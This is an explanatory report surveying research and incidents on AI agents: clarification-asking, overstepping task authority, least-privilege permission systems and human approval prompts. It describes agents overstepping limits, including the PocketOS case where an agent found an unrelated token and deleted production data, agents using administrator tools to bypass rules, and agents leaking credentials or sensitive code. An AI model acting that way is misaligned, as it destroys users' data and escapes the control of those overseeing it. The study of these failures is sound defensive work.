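| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Sonnet 4 became better at telling the two kinds of report apart without asking more unnecessary questions. Stronger encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that studied the code first and asked later would have appeared not to notice the missing details.

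The summaries are also harder to work with than most real bug reports that lack details, which tend to contain more code, error messages and file names than GPT-4o left in. Most models still did not detect that the summaries were incomplete.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the individual scores are now mainly of historical interest. A later experiment suggests that how developers organise the work matters as well as the model. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) used a similar set of shortened bug reports and split the work a single agent usually does between one part that looks for missing information and another that writes the code. Each part has a narrower job, like the separate agents in Anthropic's shop. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system fixed 69.4% of the bugs, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

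*CONTRA* (2026) reports that this approach still often misses necessary questions. Its own method collects many possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it struck the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones among the methods compared, on agents including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The harness also affects how often agents ask for missing information. In the runs by Huang and colleagues, the same five models asked in an average of 8.5% to 10.7% of incomplete tasks in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. Newer models therefore still often go ahead without the information they need.

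### Full details in advance or questions along the way

A user could prevent many of these failures by specifying every detail of the task at the start, but this takes time, and some of it would be wasted on details the agent can find or guess. In LHAW's benign variants, agents succeeded nearly every time without the missing information.

Users also can't foresee every question. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks with three to five gaps each. For example, a question about "quick pit stops" in a racing database doesn't specify how short a stop has to be. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the text of the request. Many gaps become visible only once the work has begun, so the person who writes the request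 may overlook them too.

Letting the agent decide what to ask works only if it recognises every important gap. Opus 4.6 completed 90.7% of the database tasks with full information, but 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. On the programming tasks, its completion rate dropped from 69.1% to 9.4%. These drops are larger than they would be in everyday work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never completed without asking, and an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed.

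When the agent receives the missing detail also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied it at fixed points during the work in 84 of the LHAW variants, whether or not the agent had asked (*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*). The table gives pass@3 in percent for their MCP-Atlas tasks.

| When the agent received the detail | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80 | 57 |
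| After 10% of the work | 78 | 46 |
| After 30% | 50 | 36 |
| After 50% | 44 | 36 |
| After 70% | 39 | 32 |
| After 90% | 39 | 25 |
| Never | 40 | 33 |

An early answer about the goal restored almost all of the lost success, but an answer after 70% of the work did not help, because by then the agent had built the wrong thing and had little time to start again. Gulati and colleagues conclude that details about inputs stay useful until about halfway, but agents that got them at that point succeeded 36% of the time, barely more than the 33% for agents that never got them. Some groups were very small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Late answers can still help in some cases. On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying a missing constraint after 90% of the work raised success from 56% to 68%.

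Agents tend to ask later than they should. In 300 sessions where they could ask freely, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how much the answer helps and how costly a failure would be. In simplified form, an agent should ask if

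(p₁ − p₀) × L > c,

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of success without and with the answer, L is the cost of a failure and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose a wrong payroll spreadsheet takes an hour to redo. If an answer raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%, it saves 24 minutes on average and is worth a five-minute interruption. If it raises the chance from 90% to 95%, it saves only three minutes, and the agent should make a reasonable guess. A mistake that nobody can undo makes L much larger, so the agent should then ask even if it is fairly sure.

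It is probably best for the user to state the goal and the rules at the start, and for the agent to look for inputs itself and ask about any it can't find. Answers about the goal don't help if they come late, and agents rarely ask about rules they don't know exist. If the agent explores briefly before it asks, it can find more of the gaps while the answers are still useful.

### Mistakes that a full specification doesn't prevent

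Even a detailed request leaves the agent to judge whether it has done the job correctly. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten recent models on this, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They collected 280 series of 20 programming requests from the histories of real software projects. Each request has a detailed specification, and the agent must build on the code it wrote for earlier ones. The "broken assumptions" are mistakes in that earlier code, which the agent assumes is correct.

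On average, the models completed 95% of the requests when given them one at a time, but only 51% of the full series. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, an agent would complete 20 in a row without a mistake 36% of the time (0.95^20). The measured rate of mistake-free series was 39%. The 51% is higher because it counts only the final state of the code, after agents had repaired some of their mistakes.

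Mistakes also made later requests harder. An agent that built on its own faulty code failed the next request about twice as often as one that built on correct code. Agents usually declared a request finished once their own tests passed, even if those tests missed the mistake. Having a model review the code didn't help much, because the models correctly judged whether code was right only 53% of the time.

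Some failures may still come from gaps in the specifications, which language models wrote from hidden tests. Other models checked them for missing requirements, but no person has reviewed them. But missing details can't explain the whole result, since the agents completed nearly all of the same requests individually.

Cuadron and Gupta found that even minimal outside feedback helped. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try one repair. This raised the average completion rate from 51% to 59%, although the repairs also broke more code that had worked before. Telling the agent which test had failed worked better than repeating the general message. The person checking doesn't need to be right every time, since the completion rate fell by at most 2 points when the researchers wrongly rejected one in ten correct results.

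## When agents go beyond their task: the PocketOS deletion and tests of boundaries

Overstepping means acting beyond what the task or the user authorised, and it can happen even when the agent finishes its job. In April 2026, an agent meant to be working on a test system deleted a company's live data. In experiments published since then, agents have overstepped in anywhere from under 1% to about two thirds of runs. Much of the difference comes from how vague the instructions were and what the researchers counted as overstepping.

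### How an agent deleted PocketOS's data

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

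The agent first ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a key or password did not match what the system expected. Instead of reporting the problem, it tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. At this point, the only safeguards were written rules. One prohibited destructive commands in Git, the standard version-control program, unless the user asked for them, and another prohibited guessing. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, so the first rule did not literally cover it, although its purpose clearly did. Crane's account does not mention the agent asking for approval.

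To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. The missing restriction was isolation. In an environment that contained only what the staging job required, the agent would not have found a token.

The key also gave too much access. Crane had created it to add and remove web addresses, but it worked for everything in the Railway account, which violates the principle of least privilege. Crane says he didn't know the key had such broad access and would never have stored it if he had.

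The agent then sent a single request, and Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the production data that PocketOS's customers were using. People who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a request from a program took effect at once and needed no confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place, so they were deleted too.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also listed the rules it had broken. The explanation is plausible, but the model wrote it after the fact, so it isn't a reliable record of what caused the deletion.

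A shorter tool list probably would not have helped, since the agent sent its request from an ordinary command line. A key that could only manage web addresses would have blocked the deletion, and so would keeping the key out of the staging environment. Based on Crane's description, neither restriction would have stopped the agent from doing its assigned job. A 48-hour delay would have let the deletion go ahead but made it easy to undo.

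### What Railway changed, and where the accounts differ

Crane restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to pick up their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies, his customers, reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

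Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab responded with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway now delays deletions requested by programs for 48 hours, as it already did for those made on its website, and it also delays the deletion of backups. It plans to make clearer how much access each key gives. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, where the user picks the projects an agent can reach, keys expire quickly and the agent gets a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent that also has a command line can still find an old key and bypass the server.

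Crane wrote that every Railway key has full access. Railway's Abdelwahab wrote that customers could already limit a key to one workspace, project or environment, but that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because these limits control where a key works but not what it can do there. A key limited to PocketOS's production environment might still have been able to delete the data in it.

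The immediate deletion was documented behaviour, not a malfunction. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee quoted the documentation and explained that deletions requested by programs were permanent.

PocketOS's data turned out to be recoverable anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message of 27 April in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and adds that it was "apparently in full". Abdelwahab also says that the customer has all its data back. Other reports disagree:

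- TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* credits the three-month-old backup with restoring the database.
- heise online's *AI agent deletes data* describes PocketOS as still working from that backup, with large gaps.
- The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports Railway's recovery but says that a three-month gap remained.

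The first two probably describe Crane's temporary repair. The third is harder to explain, but Crane mentions no gap in the message, so a full recovery seems more likely.

### UnderSpecBench: the same job with 32 instructions

Incidents like this one show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody counts the jobs that end as intended. In July 2026, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* introduced UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that measures overstepping under controlled conditions. It has 69 families of tasks from the everyday running of software systems, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

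Within a family, the environment and the correct action stay the same, and only the instruction changes. It varies in three ways:

- **Intent** has four levels, from a fully stated action to one the agent has to infer.
- **Target** has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several objects.
- **Possible damage** has two levels. The instruction places the action either on a contained system or on a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread.

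This makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, and 69 × 32 = 2,208 instructions in total.

The researchers tested five combinations of harness and model, without human approval of the agents' actions. A program compared the system's state before and after each run. An agent crossed a boundary if it changed the wrong object or went further than the task required, for example by using a command that deleted more than necessary. An agent could do both in one run. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent took the intended action and did nothing else.

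Agents crossed at least one boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The rate was 55.8% to 67.8% among runs in which the agent acted, which excludes those where it asked a question, refused or stopped without changing anything.

DeepSeek-v4, tested in a harness called OpenCode, had the highest rates of both safe success (36.8% of all its runs) and overstepping (46.3%). It acted in 83% of its runs, while three of the other four combinations of model and harness acted in about 48%. When it did act, it was no more likely to overstep than the others. It would look like the best of the five agents if only completed tasks were counted.

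The next table shows how much each part of the instruction mattered. The figures are percentages averaged over all five combinations, with DeepSeek-v4 counting somewhat more than the rest.

| What changed in the instruction | Agent acted | Safe success when it acted |
|---|---|---|
| Target, from clearest to vaguest | 70.9 → 59.5 | 67.9 → 8.6 |
| Intent, from clearest to vaguest | 72.3 → 58.5 | 50.9 → 29.4 |
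| Possible damage, from low to high | 65.5 → 64.0 | 42.4 → 43.0 |

A clear target mattered most. With the vaguest target, agents still acted in about 60 of every 100 runs, but only about 5 of those were correct. An agent can often work out what to do with an object if it knows which one the user means. If three branches match the description, there may be no way to tell from the environment which one is right, and an agent that acts anyway is guessing. The PocketOS agent described its own mistake in similar terms.

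The possible damage made almost no difference to what agents did. They acted about as often on a production system as on a contained one, whereas a careful employee would double-check before deleting something from production.

How often agents went further than necessary also depended on the kind of system. They did so in 14% to 38% of runs on most types of task, but in 60% for deployment and traffic control and 77% for infrastructure and monitoring. In those last two areas, many services share the same settings, so a change meant for one can affect the others.

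Some agents asked for clarification when the target was unclear, but how often they did so depended on both the model and the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of its runs in OpenAI's harness and in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in around 40% of runs in each of the two harnesses it was tested with, and DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked.

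The Haiku and Codex models were small even at the time, and most of the instructions were deliberately vague. Only 2 of the 32 versions state both the action and the target as clearly as possible. The results are therefore much better evidence of how agents respond to vague instructions than of how often they overstep at work.

### Actions the user did not authorise

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of jobs. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, started from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They turned these into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance, healthcare and software.

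Each task has an instruction from the user, criteria for completing it, and one or more specific actions that the user did not authorise. In one example, the user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and to consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum, but the user has not authorised it to post from the user's account. In one run, the agent posted sensitive code in a forum reply, then completed the task by reporting the correct fix.

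The test environment lets the agent take the unauthorised action, but the agent can always complete the task without it. Each task puts pressure on the agent, such as a convenient shortcut, an old instruction that no longer applies, or a message from someone without authority. In 118 tasks, the pressure is a planted malicious instruction or a forged approval. The agent can contact a simulated user, who answers questions and refuses unauthorised proposals but never volunteers a warning.

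Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. Rates ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort. A language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on overstepping in 97.

Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so completing a task was little evidence that an agent had stayed within bounds. The rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). As in UnderSpecBench, higher stakes had little effect. In 91 pairs of otherwise similar tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

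In 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped more often when the pressure came from a harmless source (23.5%) than when it came from a malicious one (17.6%). Defences against planted instructions would therefore miss a large part of the problem.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after adjusting for model, harness, effort and subject area. But agents may ask more on tasks where the boundary is easier to notice, so asking may not explain the whole difference. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it first made contact after the unauthorised action.

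Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness. Agents completed the task without overstepping in 75.7% of attempts, and in all three attempts for 63.6% of agent-task pairs. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, only 43% of pairs would have succeeded all three times. Many of the failures are therefore predictable, and a company could keep those tasks out of its agent's job scope. Even so, the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of pairs.

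### Why the measured rates are so far apart

The lowest rate comes from DynamicMCPBench, the benchmark with 1,168 tools. Kamiński and colleagues found that agents used a forbidden destructive tool in 75 of the 8,496 runs where one was available.

| Test | What counts as overstepping | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UnderSpecBench, runs in which the agent acted | Any change to a wrong object, or a broader action than necessary | 55.8–67.8% |
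| UnderSpecBench, all runs | The same | 27.0–46.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | An unauthorised action that the researchers named in advance | 19.2% |
| Kamiński and colleagues | Use of a forbidden destructive tool | 0.9% |

Part of the difference arises because the rates have different denominators. The 19.2% figure is best compared with the range of 27.0% to 46.3%, since both cover all runs. Several differences between the studies probably explain the rest. UnderSpecBench counts any change outside the intended one, while Zhang and colleagues count only the actions on their list and acknowledge that agents may have overstepped in other ways. Their agents could also get an answer from a user during the task, and their models were newer and mostly larger.

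The 0.9% comes from an even narrower test. It would not count an agent that used a permitted tool on the wrong file, and the agents always had the right tools available, so they had less reason to use a forbidden one.

*SNARE* (2026) reports that 19.51% of harmless coding tasks led to unauthorised actions over 10,000 runs, a rate similar to that of Zhang and colleagues. In one task, the user asked only for a database migration, and all four agents tested exposed production credentials. The two rates are probably similar by coincidence, since *SNARE* searches for scenarios that make agents overstep.

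The researchers chose tasks in which overstepping was possible and often tempting. Many everyday jobs offer no such opportunity, so these rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work. Complaints from users are closer to everyday use, though they don't give a rate per job. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in work that people delegate to agents, counts 498 cases in which an agent went outside the scope of its task and 276 in which it took a consequential step without asking, but only 81 in which it asked unnecessarily. People may be less likely to report a needless question than an unwanted deletion, but the gap is large.

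### Telling the agent where its task ends

If vague instructions cause much of the overstepping, clear limits should reduce it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of instructions that were identical except for a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agents tested deleted the passwords.

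Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired scenarios when the passage was included and in 17.1% when it was removed. Across the models that the researchers compared in several products, removing the passage raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points. Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem for benchmarks, because an agent that reads its limits in the instruction doesn't have to infer them. For someone who wants a job done safely, including the passage is an easy and effective precaution.

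The harness also made a large difference. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues found almost no such advantage for OpenHands, which averaged 18.1% in their test, against 19.6% and 19.7% for the other two harnesses. The advantage may therefore come from how a harness handles approvals in a particular setup, rather than from the harness itself.

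A November study by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the comparison with newer models. Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code each received 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers but doesn't mention that some belong to a colleague. When the request named the target directly, agents proposed a change outside the permitted scope in 0% to 3% of requests. When they had to work out the targets from a broad range of tickets, they did so in 31% to 75%.

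The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and part of the system the agent could touch. The table shows the results when the agents repeated all 128 tasks.

| | Tasks with out-of-scope changes, before | After | Tasks with the correct final result, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 | 0 | 25% | 94% |
| Codex | 54 | 0 | 34% | 99% |
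| Qwen Code | 24 | 0 | 21% | 49% |

Agents succeeded more often under this restriction, with no visible loss of capability, because it also gave them information they needed to do the job. For example, an agent told that it may delete only Alex's files also knows which files to delete. However, this result is a best case, because Yang, Zhou and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. A real user might forget a limit or get one wrong.

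PocketOS's agent also had written rules, but they failed. They were prohibitions that applied to every job, whereas the added sentences specified which objects the current job covered. An instruction confining the agent to named staging resources might have worked better than a rule against destructive commands. But Crane would have had to think of it beforehand, and he did not know that the key could delete anything.

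Zero violations in 384 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%, or 8 violations in 1,000 jobs, even if the runs were independent. That rate may be acceptable if violations only affect files that a company can restore, but it is far too high if each one could delete a production database.

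## Limiting permissions to what each task needs, and what it costs

An agent that ignores a written limit still can't get past a permission enforced by software. This matters because many agents choose tools with more access than the task needs, particularly after an error. In the tests published so far, systems that enforce least privilege blocked little legitimate work, but setting the right permissions requires knowing what a task needs, which often becomes clear only once the agent is doing it.

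### Do agents choose the least powerful tool?

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models on 544 tasks. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, offers six tools for each task. Three have ordinary permissions and three have broader ones, such as administrator access or the ability to skip validation. Any of the six can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs the broader permissions.

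The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, and the second succeeds. The powerful tools work immediately. An agent has five turns and fails the test if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of tasks. In one run, a small model had to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool returned an error and a request to try again, but the model switched to an administrator tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

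Tool errors cause most of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool too early in 53 tasks, but it was the first choice in only 5 of them. One ordinary tool had already failed in 13, and two had failed in 35. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with eight models and also ran three of them without errors. Without errors, two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in 6% to 8% of tasks. When the ordinary tools failed at first, they used one too early in 57% to 63% of tasks.

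Stronger models generally do better. In the original test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 2.6% of tasks and GPT-5.2 in 9.7%, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B failed in 64.9%. But size is a poor predictor of failure rate, since the large Qwen3.5-397B failed in 33.3%.

A model can also have a low failure rate and still leave tasks unfinished. The table shows results for the five larger models in the repeat test, as percentages of tasks. The last three columns count only tasks that an agent completed without any powerful tool.

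| Model | Powerful tool too early | Powerful tool at any point | Safe completion | With an instruction | With instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 11.9 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 50.9 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 | 19.9 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 62.9 | 3.9 | 18.8 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 | 39.5 | 51.1 |

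Sonnet 4.6 almost never used a powerful tool too early, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, whichever tools it used. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, received three temporary errors, and reported that it could not proceed. Kimi K2.5 looks fairly restrained in the first column because it usually tried all the ordinary tools first, but it then used a powerful one when repeating an earlier call would have worked.

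Agents were instructed to prefer the tool with the fewest permissions and to retry at the same permission level after an error. Labels listed each tool's type of access and a cost rating from 1 to 10. When Qwen3.5 had to publish an article in one task without the labels or the instruction, it tried one ordinary tool and then a powerful one. With labels alone, it tried all three ordinary tools before using the same powerful one. With both labels and the instruction, it retried its first call, and the retry succeeded.

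Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Combining them with the instruction worked better for three of the five models, though Qwen3.5's overall completion rate fell slightly, from 96.0% to 90.4%. Sonnet and GPT-5.2 did best with the instruction alone, perhaps because they were already cautious and benefited mainly from the advice to retry.

Training can help too. Yang, Bu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on similar tasks and reduced its failure rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no change in its general knowledge and mathematics scores. Ordinary safety training made another Qwen model refuse many more harmful requests, but its failure rate on ToolPrivBench rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

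Newer models have replaced all the models tested, and the benchmark makes errors far more common than they are in most work. Still, none of the agents was reliable enough to make enforcement unnecessary. Removing the powerful tools would not have prevented any task in this test from being completed. Real tasks may need such tools, so software has to work out which permissions are safe to withhold.

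### A calendar assistant under three systems

Suppose an assistant may read only its user's calendar, and she asks when she is free on Thursday. Google Calendar offers 37 methods (operations a program can request). Some change events or sharing settings, which this task doesn't require.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Fujitsu that starts by listing an agent's tools before the agent is deployed. Software searches the agent's code for tools, then runs the agent to confirm that each tool exists and what it does. In 500 test configurations, this process found 99.7% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist. A language model labels tools that only read data as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk.

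During the task, AgenTRIM filters the tools at every step according to what the agent proposes to do next:

- If the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it keeps access to all the low-risk tools.
- If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just the tools it named, and a second language model judges each call against a short summary of the task so far.
- If it proposes both, it gets the low-risk tools and has to propose the high-risk calls again later.

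The calendar assistant can therefore look up Thursday's events freely. If it tries to book a meeting, the judge should reject the booking because the user asked only about free time. But AgenTRIM also treats a tool that reads a colleague's calendar as low-risk by default, so it would not enforce the rule about the user's own calendar unless someone changed the labels.

MiniScope uses the permissions that an application already has. Google groups its calendar methods into 17 permissions, many of which overlap. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, found that 24 of the 37 methods are available through more than one route. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and a solver chooses the set of permissions v that minimises

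Σ cost(v) × x(v),

where x(v) is 1 if MiniScope grants the permission and 0 if it doesn't. Every call in the plan must be covered by at least one granted permission. The cost is the number of methods that a permission allows. For example, suppose a plan has two calls. The narrowest permission for the first allows three methods, and the narrowest for the second allows four. If a third permission covers both calls and allows only five methods, the solver chooses it, because five is less than seven.

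The user then refuses the new permissions or approves them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's login credentials away from the agent and checks every call. Zhu and colleagues applied the solver to real products in late 2025 and found that ChatGPT's calendar connection requested permissions covering 12 methods when it needed only 5. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete events, although the product only offered to read them.

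Counting methods can misrank the permissions this assistant might use. Google has one permission for reading events in general and another for reading events only on calendars the user owns. The second allows more methods, so MiniScope ranks it as broader. For a call that both permissions allow, the solver would choose the first, which exposes more people's calendars.

A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, have several smallest sets, each allowing different operations. The same is true of 3.2% of tasks in Google's applications.

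*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, which issues a short-lived permission, called a lease, for each operation. A language model drafts the lease from the user's request, and a fixed program checks it before the agent acts. A lease for the Thursday question would name the operation (reading events), the calendar (the user's own), how many times the agent may do it, and when the permission expires.

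The program also checks where each detail came from. Only the user's request can determine whose calendar the agent reads, so a note in one of her events can't authorise it to open a colleague's calendar. This enforces the rule exactly, but it could block the agent if the user later asks for a time that suits everyone invited to a meeting. The names would come from the invitation, so her request would have to authorise the agent to take them from there.

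### What the three systems cost

| | AgenTRIM | MiniScope | IntentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Higher than without it, on 97 tasks | No comparison | No live test |
| Added time | About 85% | 1–6%, without the user's time | Not measured |
| Legitimate work blocked | No separate figure | No error rate, but 18–60% of requests needed confirmation | 2 of 2,556 checks failed |

AgenTRIM has the only direct comparison of task success, and the restricted agent did better, though the restriction itself may not be the reason. Task success fell significantly when Betser and colleagues removed the component that summarises progress after each step, so the summaries probably helped the agent keep track of its work. The extra model calls also doubled the cost.

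MiniScope chooses permissions with an ordinary program, which is much faster than using a language model. It added 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per request. Requests that involved several applications took 5.2 seconds with MiniScope and 20.5 seconds when Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 choose the permissions instead. The confirmation rates come from a simulation of three months of Gmail use, and their range reflects different attitudes to granting permanent access.

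When Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded actions through IntentCap, it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in one set and passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks against known correct answers. A replay can't show whether a working agent would recover from a refusal, and the researchers left latency to future work. All three systems are also designed to limit the damage from manipulated inputs.

These gaps are typical. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as security.

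### When a task needs more than anyone expected

Granting exactly the right permissions requires knowing what the task will involve. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. To summarise the open issues in one project, the assistant needs two read-only tools. A common type of access key gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. A key that can only read that one project would be safer, but the user's next request is to fix a failing build, and the key would not allow the necessary code changes. The request after that may involve another project.

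The simplest way to limit an agent's permissions is to give it a fixed role. The company decides once what a calendar assistant or a coding assistant may do, and nobody has to approve anything later. But the role must cover every task the agent might get, so it is too broad for most of them. *PRISM* (2026) reduces these excess permissions by learning roles from records of earlier tasks and assigning each new task to one of them. The learned roles contained 78.3% fewer permissions than full access, and agents completed 78.2% of tasks with them. The system correctly judged whether a task needed a permission 88.7% of the time.

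A per-task grant fits the task more closely, but it depends on how the user words the request. PAuth, described in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), derives the permitted operations from the request and prompts the user about anything else. If she tells the agent to pay the bill in an attached file, the request doesn't contain the amount or the recipient. The agent has to look these up before it submits the task, or PAuth will prompt her about the payment. According to *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), an earlier benchmark found that coding agents writing their own grants often leave out permissions they need and include ones they don't.

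The agent can also request permissions as it works. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, a system that handles such requests for coding agents. In one task, the agent has to change a timeout setting in one file and make the same change in a second. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests the second file, PORTICO grants access because the task's rules list that file as available on demand, then withdraws access when that part of the work is done. PORTICO denies a request for an unrelated notes file. The agent doesn't get all its access at the start, but somebody still has to anticipate which files it might need.

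Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose putting a price on additional permissions. An agent would start with a few and borrow others for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Each loan would use up a budget that refills gradually. Reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3 and changing settings 9. The price would also rise as the agent came closer to a forbidden combination of powers, by a factor of

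1 / (1 − φ),

where φ is the share of the combination it already has. For a combination of three powers, the factor is 1.5 after the first and 3 after the second, and the system refuses the third. An agent would see these prices while planning and could return what it no longer needed. The proposal is untested, and its designers acknowledge that a model has no inherent reason to save its budget, so software outside the model would still have to enforce the limits.

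### How much people catch

When neither a role nor a grant covers an action, most systems ask a person. This should handle unexpected needs well, because the person can consider the specific action. But users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

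Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced one permission prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. But that makes it harder to explain the decline during sessions, which is consistent with the idea that frequent prompts tire people.

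Some users turn off permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that 80 involved users who had approved all actions in advance. Another 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

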